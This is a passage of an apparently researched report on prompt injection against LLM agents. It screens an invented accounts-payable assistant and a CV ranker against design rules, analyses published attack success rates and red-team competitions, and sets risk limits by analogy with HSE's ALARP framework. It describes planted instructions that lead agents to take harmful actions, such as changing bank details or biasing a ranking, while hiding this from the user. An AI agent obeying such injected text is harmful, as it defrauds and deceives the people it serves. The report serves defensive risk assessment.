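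The finding shows that people attempt this kind of manipulation, but not that it works. At least one person tested some of the papers on leading models of the time and reported that the models detected the hidden text and did not follow it. The International Conference on Machine Learning treated the attempt itself as scientific misconduct. It also barred its 2025 reviewers from using language models to write their reviews, so it both prohibited the attack and withheld the task from models.

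Businesses face the same problem when they ask a model for advice. Microsoft describes a hypothetical chief financial officer who asks an assistant to research cloud suppliers. The assistant strongly recommends one of them, and the company commits millions to a contract. The assistant had been manipulated weeks earlier, when the officer clicked a "Summarize with AI" button on a blog post. The assistant did not sign anything or spend any money itself. In a post quoted by Willison, Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, also says an attacker may simply want to bias an agent's opinion while it shops.

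Meta says that its rule does not sufficiently protect against agents' mistakes, hallucinations and excessive privileges, or against less serious results of prompt injection, such as misinformation in an agent's answer. It also says that designs that follow the rule can still fail, for example when a user confirms a warning without reading it, and that the rule supplements least privilege but does not replace it. One of the rule's developers has described it as a minimum bar.

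This is a fair defence of the rule, but the rule still doesn't screen judgement tasks. A manipulated CV score counts as misinformation in an answer, which Meta places among the lower-consequence outcomes. That may be right for a restaurant recommendation, but it is harder to accept when the answer decides who gets a job or which supplier receives a contract worth millions.

The privilege-drop rule can catch these tasks if the organisation treats the decision itself as a privilege. An applicant has no right to decide who gets an interview, so a model that is reading the applicant's CV should not decide it either. However, David C states the rule in terms of access to tools, and a reviewer who checks only tools would approve the CV ranker.

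Organisations can close this gap by adding a question to the screen about whether anyone who writes the input stands to gain from the output. If so, and if people will act on the output without judging the material themselves, the reviewer should treat the output as an action with property C. The CV ranker would then need the same scrutiny as an agent that sends the interview invitations itself.

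### Screening the accounts-payable assistant

The invented accounts-payable assistant fails all three rules.

| Rule | What the assistant has | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal trifecta | The ledger, supplier emails and invoices, and a tool for replying to emails | A supplier could obtain a competitor's prices |
| Agents Rule of Two | A: emails, invoices and ledger descriptions. B: the ledger and payment system. C: replies, changes to bank details and payments | One session combines all three properties |
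| Privilege-drop rule | Access to 400 suppliers' records and the power to release payments | No supplier has these privileges |

Removing the reply tool would not be enough. The assistant could still change bank details and release payments, so it would still have property C. It might also still have the lethal trifecta, because an attacker who received a payment could read a small amount of information from the ledger in the payment reference.

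Accepting emails only from the company's 400 suppliers would not remove property A. A supplier may want to see a competitor's prices, or a criminal may have taken over a supplier's mailbox. The assistant would also still read suppliers' text in the ledger.

Without property B, the assistant could not check invoices against the ledger, which is a large part of its job. Without property C, it could read invoices and suggest what to pay, but staff would have to change bank details and release about 1,000 payments a month. This arrangement would satisfy the Rule of Two, although a false invoice could still influence the suggestions. Meta's one-way switch would not fix the original design, because the assistant has to read an invoice, consult the ledger and then pay, which is the path from A through B to C.

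The privilege-drop rule shows the company more precisely what to change. A supplier may submit an invoice, ask about its own account and request a change to its own bank details. While the assistant reads that supplier's email, it should be able to do only these things. It could record a request for new bank details, but it could not approve the request, look up another supplier or release a payment. If the company cannot confirm who sent the email, the assistant should have even less access.

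Making every agent pass could rule out the most useful ones. McKerchar argues in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article from the security company Sophos, that the most useful agents have all three parts of the trifecta because they read private data, use outside information and take action. He has seen pilot projects fail because restrictions made the agents ineffective. He notes that the best-known attacks are still research demonstrations, although Google found a 32% rise in malicious injection attempts on public web pages between November 2025 and February 2026.

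An organisation may therefore have good reasons to keep a task that fails the screen. But the accounts-payable assistant can pay out up to £250,000 a day, and its usefulness alone does not justify that risk. To keep the current design, the company has to estimate how often an attack would succeed and how much it would lose.

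## Estimating how often an attack will succeed

Testers measure resistance to prompt injection with the attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. They give a model an ordinary task, plant the attacker's instructions in something it reads, and check whether the model carries them out.

Attack success rates for a single model can vary widely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which reports the company's pre-release tests, also gives results for the previous version, Claude Opus 4.8. Attacks on that model succeeded in 0.5% of attempts in one test and 31.5% in another. Extra safeguards lowered the second rate to 0.08%. A rate is therefore useful only when reported with the number of attempts, the surface (the setting the model works in, such as a browser, a code repository or a set of business tools), the safeguards in use, and the attacker's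 skill.

### A public competition to hijack 13 models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded.

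In each of the 41 scenarios, an agent was partway through a harmless task when it read something the attacker had partly written, such as an email or a file. The attacker had to make the agent take a specific harmful action. In most scenarios, the agent's final reply also had to give the user no sign that anything was wrong.

Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks worked most often on agents that used business tools (4.8%), followed by agents that operated a computer by mouse and keyboard (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%). More capable models were not reliably safer. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation between a model's score on a science exam and its resistance to attack.

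These percentages depend on what the testers count as an attempt. Participants could try an attack, look at the agent's response, and submit the attack for judging only if it looked promising. Dziemian and colleagues divided the 8,648 successes by all attempts, which gives 3.2%. Dividing by the 67,634 submissions instead gives 12.8%. A company comparing two published rates has to check that both use the same denominator.

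A low average success rate can also hide weak spots. Only 0.5% of roughly 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew which action to trigger, while a stranger emailing a company would have to guess both.

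The requirement to hide the attack, by contrast, lowers the measured success rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only 8.5% of attempts also met the conditions on its reply. For a company that cannot recall a payment, the 16% matters more, because the company loses the money even if it notices the attack.

The competition also shows how much the attacker's skill matters. Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks and ran them again on every model. The success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 0.5% to 2.5%, because the set excluded beginners' failed attempts. The 44 attacks in the set that had originally succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks developed on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. A vendor that tests a strong model with attacks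 collected from weak ones will therefore underestimate how often attacks on it can succeed.

### One model on three surfaces

Anthropic reports the following results for Opus 4.8 with extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it acts.

| Surface | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success | Successful attempts with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
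| Coding | 200 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% |
| Computer use | 200 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 5.11% |
| Browser | 10 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% |

Testers made ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios, and about 406 of the 1,290 attempts worked, which gives the 31.5%. They broke 81 scenarios, or 63%, at least once. With safeguards, only one attempt succeeded, or 0.08%. Someone could alarm or reassure the same customer by choosing whether to quote the 63% or the 0.08%.

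The tests differed in their attackers as well as their surfaces, though VentureBeat treats the spread as a difference between surfaces. The coding and computer-use tests used Shade, an automated attack tool from Gray Swan, while the browser attacks came from professional red-teamers, people who attack systems to find their weaknesses. Shade had been tuned on earlier models for the coding test, but in the computer-use test it could optimise its attacks directly on the test cases. The browser is also not the weakest surface for every model. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, another Anthropic model, succeeded in 0.93% of browser attempts and 2.25% of computer-use attempts.

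The same setting can lower the attack success rate on one surface and raise it on another. Without extended thinking, Opus 4.8's rate rose to 17.44% in coding but fell to 17.8% in the browser. A company should look for results measured with the settings it plans to use.

A company should also check whether it will have the same safeguards as the tests. The coding and computer-use tests used probes, which inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. The browser test used auto mode, which combines probes with software that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls. Anthropic offers auto mode in some of its own products. A company that builds its own agent around the same model cannot assume it has this protection, so it should start from the attack success rates measured without safeguards.

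Attack success rates from different years are hard to compare, even when they come from the same developer. Anthropic reported a success rate for browser attacks of 8.0% against Opus 4.5 without safeguards and 1.4% with improved safeguards. The rate for the later Opus 4.8 was 31.5% without safeguards, but the Opus 4.5 test used an automated attacker with 100 attempts per environment, so comparing the two rates does not show which model is more robust.

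### Recent results from Anthropic and OpenAI

Opus 5, released in July 2026, resisted attacks much better than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Anthropic tested it on 1,130 attacks from a newer Gray Swan competition with 28 scenarios, choosing attacks that had worked across several models. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, compared with 0.5% for Opus 4.8. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

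Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, succeeded 3.1% of the time with one attempt and 20.0% within 15. A single attempt on Sol was more likely to work than 15 attempts on Opus 5. Among other developers' models, Muse Spark had the lowest rate, at 16.5% within 15 attempts.

Anthropic has an interest in this comparison, but some of the conditions favoured its competitors. It tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have included safeguards. However, Opus 5 had an advantage because the attacks came from the first quarter of 2026, before its release, so participants had not tailored them to it.

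OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports an attack success rate within 15 attempts of 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. These figures show that Astra is considerably more robust than Sol, but they aren't comparable with Opus 5's 2.0% because OpenAI used a different set of 1,810 attacks. Sol's rate on that set was also higher than the 20.0% Anthropic reported for it.

A different attacker can reverse the ranking of models. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) reports how often indirect attacks by GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, succeeded on the three GPT-5.6 models: 3.77% of the time on Sol, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna. Luna had the lowest rate there but the highest in Anthropic's comparison, where the success rates within 15 attempts were 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna.

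TechRepublic also reports that about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks on Sol succeeded. Those attacks arrived through the chat, so the figure is of little use to a company whose model reads strangers' emails. Attacks through emails are indirect, and the success rate for indirect attacks was about 75 times higher.

### The chance of at least one success

An attacker who fails can try again. Suppose every attempt has the same probability p of success, and no attempt affects another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

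1 − (1 − p)^k

This formula can be tested against developers' own measurements. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results for 1, 10 and 100 attempts on Opus 4.5, using an earlier set of strong attacks from Gray Swan. VentureBeat reports results for 1 and 200 attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 in a computer-use test without safeguards.

| Model | Success rate for one attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted chance of success | Measured |
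|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |

The prediction is too high every time, and the errors are largest when the rate is high and there are many attempts. The formula assumes that p is the same in every scenario, but some scenarios are much easier to attack than others.

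If half of all attempts succeed in one of ten scenarios and none succeed in the other nine, the average success rate is 5%. At that rate, the formula predicts a 99% chance of success within 100 attempts. The average chance is actually 10%, because an attacker will almost certainly succeed in the easy scenario and never succeed in the others. Since (1 − p)^k is a convex function of p, applying the formula to an average p overstates the average chance of success across scenarios unless they are all equally difficult.

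Opus 5's computer-use results show how much success rates can vary across real scenarios. Anthropic made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, with extended thinking and no safeguards. Of the 2,800 attempts, 15 (0.54%) succeeded. All 15 were in the same scenario, where the success rate was 7.5%. If every scenario had been equally difficult, about nine would have had at least one success.

This matters because a company's risk depends on which of the 14 scenarios its task resembles. An attacker with 50 attempts has a 98% chance of success if the task resembles the scenario that failed, but the chance may be close to zero if it resembles the other 13. Putting the average rate of 0.54% into the formula gives 24%, which would be wrong in both cases. The formula is still useful, but p should come from tests of the company's own system.

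The formula also doesn't account for learning. An attacker who sees why an attempt failed can improve the next one, which raises p over time. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually cannot practise on the system they plan to attack, and that repeated attempts make it more likely that someone will notice the attack. A company can make practice harder by revealing little about how its agent works, and can improve detection by alerting staff to failed attacks.

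Vendors often report the share of attacks a model resists, which makes small differences hard to see. OpenAI says that Astra resists 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for Sol. At those rates, an attacker with 50 attempts would have a 10% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra and an 85% chance against Sol. Since OpenAI also used GPT-Red to train Astra, these results are weaker evidence about attackers who use other methods.

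### What a result of zero proves

With auto mode on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 browser scenarios. The Decoder concluded in its headline that Opus 5 "may have solved browser-based prompt injection."

An attack that never succeeds in testing may still have a success rate above zero. By the rule of three, if an attack has not succeeded in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 3/n. This is because an attack with success rate p has a (1 − p)^n chance of never succeeding in n trials, and that chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.

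For 129 scenarios, the upper bound is about 2.3%, so an attacker might still be able to break up to one in 43 scenarios of this kind within ten attempts. We use the number of scenarios as n because ten attempts in the same scenario are not independent. If attackers cannot break a scenario, all ten attempts will fail for the same reason. Using all 1,290 attempts as n would give a misleadingly low bound of 0.23%.

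The bound also applies only to scenarios like those in the test. Anthropic tested an agent that used a browser through its own product, Claude Cowork. The accounts-payable assistant reads invoices and releases payments through different software, so 129 successes in a browser provide little evidence about its weaknesses.

Without safeguards, attackers broke 11 of the same 129 scenarios when Opus 5 used extended thinking, so the zero does not mean that the model itself resists every attack. No attack succeeded against Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, with auto mode, but 29.7% of attempts succeeded without safeguards. Most of the protection for Mythos 5 therefore came from auto mode, and a customer who uses the model without it would lose that protection. Anthropic describes attackers who refined their methods against the model, but does not mention whether they could also practise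 against auto mode.

### Why a large number of attacks can give a false sense of security

Tests with a fixed list of known attacks have often overstated how well defences hold up against adaptive attackers. Adding more attacks to the list does not necessarily solve the problem, because many of them may be variations on the same trick.

*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran two automated attack tools against the same small model on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and found 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and found 4,282.

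The researchers then trained one copy of the model to resist PISmith's attacks and another to resist RL-Hammer's. They tested both copies on 40 difficult tasks with three attacks that neither had been trained on. The copy trained on the larger collection did worse, with attackers hijacking 19 of the 40 tasks in its worst result, compared with 11 for the other copy.

A difference of eight tasks could be partly due to chance, and the researchers had chosen tasks that simple attacks could already break. But they saw the same pattern in three of the four setups they tried. Their explanation is that an attack tool tends to reuse a trick once it works. Both tools had checks to encourage variety, but these measured differences in wording, and RL-Hammer could satisfy its check by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

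People also repeat their own attacks. In the Gray Swan competition, Dziemian and colleagues found 63 nearly identical successful attacks from one participant. The attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Counting them as 63 separate discoveries would greatly exaggerate the variety of attacks the competition found, but they also show that one good attack can work in many scenarios and on several models.

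If a vendor says that its product withstood thousands of attacks, a buyer should ask how many different techniques the attackers used, how many attempts they made per scenario, what share of scenarios they broke, and whether they could revise their attacks while the vendor's safeguards were switched on. Without these answers, the buyer does not have a usable success rate.

### Testing one's own system

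A company can get a better estimate by attacking a copy of its own agent. The AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a suitable design. Each test combines an ordinary user task with an instruction planted in a tool result, and is scored separately on whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal. Reflection also measures how many tasks the agent completes without an attack.

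A company needs to know both the attack success rate and the share of user tasks completed, because an agent can resist attacks by abandoning its work. In one of Reflection's two tests, attacks on the model Kimi K3 succeeded only 0.2% of the time, but the share of user tasks it completed fell from 81.7% to 76.2% when attacks were present. Attacks on Reflection's own model, Beam, succeeded more often, at 3.6%, but it completed almost as many tasks with attacks present as without them.

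The measured success rate also depends on the test tasks. Attacks on Meta's Muse Glimmer succeeded 3.0% of the time in one test and 17.0% in the other. Reflection also warns that its results are not directly comparable with published scores on the benchmarks it adapted, because it ran the models in its own agent software. For the same reason, a company should test its complete agent, including the prompt, tools, memory and safeguards, not just the model.

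For the accounts-payable assistant, the company would set up a separate mailbox, a copy of the ledger with invented data, and a payment tool that records payments without sending them. Each of the 21 or more paths in its inventory needs a specific harmful goal, such as changing a supplier's bank details after reading an invoice.

The testers should try several techniques on each path and revise them after every failure. They should run each attack more than once, since a model may respond differently to the same text. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed. Tests of attacks that work through stored memory should continue over several sessions.

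The company should report a separate rate for each path. If testers make 100 attempts on each of the 21 paths and succeed ten times, all by hiding text in invoices to change bank details, the average rate is under 0.5%, but the rate on the path that leads to stolen payments is 10%.

By the rule of three, testers need about 150 independent attempts without a success to establish with 95% confidence that the attack success rate on a path is below 2%, and about 1,500 to establish that it is below 0.2%. Rewordings of one attack do not count as independent attempts, so few companies will be able to establish a rate below 0.2% for every path. They can concentrate their testing on the paths that lead to payments and changes of bank details, and accept more uncertainty about the rest.

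### An estimate for the accounts-payable assistant

Suppose the company expects 50 hostile attempts a year among the roughly 12,000 invoices it receives. All the figures in this example are invented. A real company could base its first estimate of hostile attempts on the number of fraudulent invoices and phishing emails its staff already catch.

If there are 50 independent attempts in a year and each has a 0.2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.998^50, or 9.5%. If each has a 2% chance, it is 64%.

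The lower rate matches Opus 5's result for a single attempt in the Gray Swan test. The higher rate is also plausible for Opus 5, since 3.7% of browser attempts against it succeeded without safeguards. The higher rate is for a single attempt, whereas Opus 5's 2.0% figure is the chance that an attack succeeds within 15 attempts.

The number of attempts is uncertain too, because sending another email takes an attacker almost no effort. Participants in the competition averaged 585 attempts each. If the company received 100 hostile attempts a year instead of 50, the chance of at least one success would be 18% at the lower success rate and 87% at the higher.

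The company cannot determine from published results which rate applies to its assistant, because no developer has tested that combination of mailbox, ledger and payment system. Until the company runs its own tests, it has no good reason to assume the 9.5% rate.

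## Setting the level of risk that is too high

A company needs to know more than the likelihood of an attack to decide whether to accept the risk. The accounts-payable assistant may have a 9.5% or a 64% chance of at least one successful attack in a year, and a company that expected large savings might accept either. A task should therefore pass two tests. The first is a risk limit, a level of residual risk above which the company will not deploy the model, whatever the benefit. This limit covers harms that the company or other people could not bear, such as bankruptcy. For tasks within the limit, the second test compares the expected loss with the benefit.

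The company needs both tests. If it only compared losses with benefits, a large enough saving would justify risking its survival. If it only had a limit, it could keep an assistant that never threatened the company but lost more to fraud each year than it saved.

### Comparing the expected loss with the benefit

The expected yearly loss is the average amount that attacks would cost the company if it could live through the same year many times:

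expected yearly loss = attempts × success rate × loss per success

Suppose the assistant saves £120,000 a year in staff time and a successful attack costs £400,000 on average, roughly what the company pays its suppliers in four working days. These figures are invented, as is the figure of 50 hostile attempts a year.

| Success rate | Expected successes a year | Expected yearly loss | Benefit minus loss |
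|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.1 | £40,000 | £80,000 |
| 0.6% | 0.3 | £120,000 | £0 |
| 2% | 1 | £400,000 | −£280,000 |

The company breaks even when the expected loss equals the benefit:

break-even success rate = yearly benefit / (attempts × loss per success)

Here the break-even success rate is £120,000 / (50 × £400,000), or 0.6%. The two plausible success rates, 0.2% and 2%, are on either side of it, so the comparison does not show whether the assistant is worth having.

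Testing could narrow the gap. By the rule of three, about 500 independent test attempts without a success would show with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 0.6%. But the number of real attempts a year and the loss per success would still be guesses. With 100 attempts a year, the break-even rate falls to 0.3%. If a fraud also went unnoticed for longer and cost £800,000, the rate falls to 0.15%, which is below even the optimistic estimate. The company should vary all the inputs to this calculation before it trusts a favourable result.

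### A limit that no saving can offset

Now suppose the company has such thin reserves that one large fraudulent payment could ruin it, and its directors will accept at most a 1-in-1,000 chance of ruin in any year. At a success rate of 0.2%, the chance of at least one successful attack is 9.5%, about 95 times the limit. At a success rate of 2%, it is about 640 times the limit. The limit does not depend on the saving, so the result would be the same if the company saved £12 million instead of £120,000.

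Even if only one in ten successful attacks took enough money to ruin the company, the yearly chance of ruin at the lower success rate would still be about 1%, ten times the limit.

To pass with 50 attempts a year, the success rate p would have to satisfy 1 − (1 − p)^50 ≤ 0.001, so p could be at most about 0.002%, or one success in 50,000 attempts. Demonstrating this by the rule of three would take about 150,000 independent attempts without a single success. No ordinary company can reach that level of assurance through testing. It is much more likely to meet the limit by ensuring that a successful attack cannot take a ruinous amount.

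The result is less extreme for a system that outsiders can hardly reach. If the company expected only one hostile attempt a year, a success rate of 0.1% would meet the limit, and about 3,000 independent attempts without a success could demonstrate that rate. That is a lot of testing, but a large organisation could do it.

### Writing the limit down before making the estimates

The company should write down the limit before anyone starts testing, even though it needs its estimates to apply it. By the time the results arrive, a team has spent months building the assistant and a manager has probably promised the savings. If they then find a 9.5% chance of a successful attack, they can persuade themselves that 10% was always tolerable. They can still revise a signed and dated limit, but they have to explain why.

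The company should also decide before testing how it will measure the success rate, because a team that chooses afterwards which rate to quote can meet almost any limit. Similarly, *Article 9* of the EU's AI Act, which covers risk management, requires developers to test systems classified as high-risk against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds".

A usable limit specifies the harm, who would suffer it, the period and the highest acceptable probability. For the accounts-payable assistant, it might read: "The chance that attacks through the assistant cost us more than our cash reserves must be no more than 1 in 1,000 a year, calculated from the highest attack success rate found on any path." The person who signs it should be answerable for the loss and, preferably, not have a project that depends on the outcome.

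Some risk limits can be set without a number. An employer could decide that no applicant may lose an interview solely because of a ranking that another applicant was able to alter. A CV ranker that reads all the applications together and decides who gets an interview would violate that limit, however rarely attempts to manipulate it succeeded.

A risk limit that the company sets in advance may be far too strict. The company can test this by first applying the limit to something it already does, such as letting a clerk make bank transfers. If the limit would forbid that, the company has either set it too low or found a problem with its transfers.

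### Tolerability bands and "as low as reasonably practicable"

Regulators of dangerous industries have worked on the same question for decades. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001 by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, the regulator of workplace safety, sorts risks into three bands:

- In the unacceptable region, the regulator rules out an activity whatever its benefits, unless someone can modify it to reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to keep it.
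- In the tolerable region, people put up with a risk in return for benefits, provided that those responsible assess it properly, keep it as low as reasonably practicable and review it periodically.
- In the broadly acceptable region, the risk is insignificant or under adequate control, and the regulator does not usually demand more.

HSE quantifies the boundaries only for the risk of death. The upper limit of the tolerable region is a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. A yearly risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable for both groups.

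The accounts-payable company borrows its 1-in-1,000 limit from this scheme only by analogy, because HSE's limit applies to deaths and the company's applies to bankruptcy. HSE describes its figures as guidelines to interpret with common sense. In its earlier document on nuclear power stations, where the framework began, HSE also said that other industries need not adopt exactly the same limits. Still, the limit is lenient, because HSE derived it for the activities that are hardest to control. HSE says it rarely has any effect, since most industries do much better. In British construction, for example, the yearly death rate in 1999/2000 was about 1 in 21,000. A risk 95 times the limit is therefore hard to defend.

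HSE's framework combines three simpler rules, two of which correspond to the company's two tests. An equity-based rule gives everyone a right to a certain level of protection, which in practice becomes a fixed limit. A utility-based rule compares the costs and benefits of reducing a risk, but HSE objects that it sets no upper bound on the risk. A technology-based rule requires state-of-the-art controls regardless of circumstances. HSE points out that this would make furniture factories install the equipment that keeps medicine factories clinically clean. With prompt injection, a company could also satisfy this rule by buying the best detector on the market and still face an intolerable risk.

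"As low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, requires more than an even balance of cost and benefit. In Edwards v. The National Coal Board, which HSE considers the leading case, the Court of Appeal weighed the risk from the roof and sides of a mine road against the measures needed to eliminate it, and held that cost counts for less as the risk grows. HSE allows decision-makers to skew the balance deliberately in favour of safety, so that they reject a safety measure only when its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

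Suppose an extra check on the assistant would cost £15,000 a year and reduce the expected loss from £40,000 to £30,000. On a plain comparison, the company would reject the check because it costs £5,000 more than it saves. Under ALARP, the company would probably adopt it, because £15,000 is not grossly disproportionate to the £10,000 of losses avoided. HSE also expects recognised good practice as a minimum, whatever the risk estimates are. By the same reasoning, a company could not use a low measured attack success rate to justify skipping basic controls.

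The framework remains in use. In 2025, HSE was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but said it did not intend to change the framework's principles.

### What the NIST framework and the EU AI Act require

Neither of the best-known frameworks for AI specifies what an organisation's limit should be. *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that it does not prescribe risk tolerance. Where no established guidelines exist, organisations should define a reasonable tolerance themselves. The framework does say that if a system presents an unacceptable risk, for example because severe harm is already occurring or a catastrophe is possible, the organisation should safely stop developing and deploying it until the risk can be sufficiently managed. NIST is revising the framework.

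The EU AI Act is binding law, but its test of acceptability is nearly as open. Article 9 requires developers of high-risk systems to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, control those they cannot eliminate, and make sure the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable". Both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk of the system must meet this test. The article does not define "acceptable" or set a numerical limit.

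*Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* criticised the European Commission's original approach to acceptable risk as unworkable and argued that the judgement should take account of reasonableness and of costs and benefits. The Act's final text limits the duty to reduce risk to what is technically feasible, but two careful developers could still disagree about whether a risk is acceptable.

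The European Commission's *Article 15* deals with manipulation more directly, requiring high-risk systems to be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". Measures against such attacks must suit the circumstances and risks and, where appropriate, address inputs designed to make a model err. A hidden line in a CV seems to fit this description well. Resilience is a matter of degree, though, and this article sets no limit on how many attacks may succeed either.

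These provisions do not yet apply because the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. This amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems, which the Act lists in Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by Annex I. The delay gives the EU's standardisation committee time to publish standards explaining how developers can comply, and those standards may eventually make "acceptable" more precise.

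Annex III includes recruitment, so the rules will matter to anyone who sells a CV ranker in the EU. The accounts-payable assistant probably falls outside them. Article 9 covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which do not normally include theft from a company's bank account. The company has to set its own limit for a task like paying invoices.

### Whether the likelihood of an attack should count

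Security specialists disagree about how much weight to give a measured attack success rate. One side assumes an attacker will take control of the model and considers only the impact. David C's advice for the NCSC leans toward this view, since it treats a successful injection as direct access to the agent's tools. Under this approach, a company considers what harm a stranger could do with those tools and withholds the task from the model if that harm would be intolerable, however rarely attacks succeed.

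David C says the best anyone can hope for is to reduce the likelihood or impact of attacks, so the impact-only rule simplifies his position. It is still a natural simplification for a company that doubts its own estimates.

HSE's approach gives the rule some support. HSE notes that health and safety regulation often puts severity ahead of probability, particularly when the risks are very uncertain, and cites the release of genetically modified organisms as an example. It also does not treat a lack of evidence of risk as evidence that there is no risk.

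The opposing view is that measured robustness and layered defences deserve some weight. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, accepts that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general but adds that "we are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases". His evidence is the improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 in Anthropic's tests. A company that considers only the impact of a successful attack would have no reason to prefer the newer model, or to pay for safeguards that make such attacks even less frequent.

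HSE also partly supports this side. It warns that decisions based on worst cases can be far from realistic, with costs out of proportion to their benefits. It also allows that a persistent lack of evidence of harm, after a thorough search, may be some evidence that the risk is low.

#### Attackers choose the weakest point

Average failure rates work reasonably well for accidents but less well for attacks, because an attacker looks for the places where safeguards are weakest.

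Suppose the accounts-payable assistant's paths differed as much as the scenarios in Anthropic's computer-use test of Opus 5, so that attacks succeeded 0.54% of the time on average but 7.5% of the time on the weakest path. At the average rate, the expected yearly loss would be £108,000, and the assistant would pass the comparison by £12,000. If attackers found the weakest path and sent all 50 attempts through it, the expected loss would be £1.5 million. The company should therefore use the rate for the weakest path that leads to a serious loss.

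Attackers also decide how many attempts to make. If word spreads that the company's assistant is easy to fool, it will receive far more than 50 hostile invoices a year. A higher success rate therefore tends to bring more attempts. Because the formula for expected loss treats the two as independent, it will understate the danger when they rise together.

#### A success rate can change overnight

A test measures a model's resistance to the attacks that testers knew about at the time. Someone may publish a more effective attack the next day, and it may work on many models, as some attacks in the Gray Swan competition did.

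Suppose that for eleven months each hostile attempt on the assistant has a 0.2% chance of working, and the company receives 46 attempts. The chance that at least one works is about 9%. In the twelfth month, criminals start using a new attack that works half the time, and they try it four times. The chance that at least one of these attempts works is 94%. A risk estimate made in January would have been accurate until December, when it would have been far too low.

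HSE similarly warns that analysts using accident statistics should question the assumption of a constant accident rate when technology changes. The rate can take years to change, as it did with SQL injection. David C recalls that the attack was first described in the 1990s but peaked only around 2010, by which time SQL had become a core part of many websites. A company that has seen few prompt injection attempts so far cannot assume that the number will stay low.

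#### Layers help if they fail separately

Supporters of layered defences can point to large measured gains and use simple arithmetic to estimate even larger ones. If 0.2% of attacks manipulate the model and a separate detector catches 90% of those, only 0.02% get through. With 50 attempts a year, the chance of at least one success falls from 9.5% to about 1%.

This calculation assumes that the detector catches attacks that fool the model as often as it catches other attacks. An attacker who can practise against both will look for wording that gets past both, and in the worst case the detector adds no protection. Even the optimistic figure of 1% is ten times the company's limit on the risk of ruin.

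HSE's ranking of safeguards in nuclear plants transfers well to language model agents. The best design avoids the hazard, the next best relies on passive or continuously available protection, and the weakest relies on something that has to respond to a fault. For an agent, these roughly correspond to leaving out a dangerous tool, having a bank cap the agent's payments, and running a detector that must recognise each attack. Of the three, only the detector's performance depends on the attacker's wording.

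David C notes that attackers will probably have to refine their attacks, so failed tool calls may reveal an attack early. Reducing the likelihood that each attempt succeeds can therefore still help, because it gives staff more time to notice the attack. This only works if someone is watching and can switch the assistant off.

#### Where each approach works

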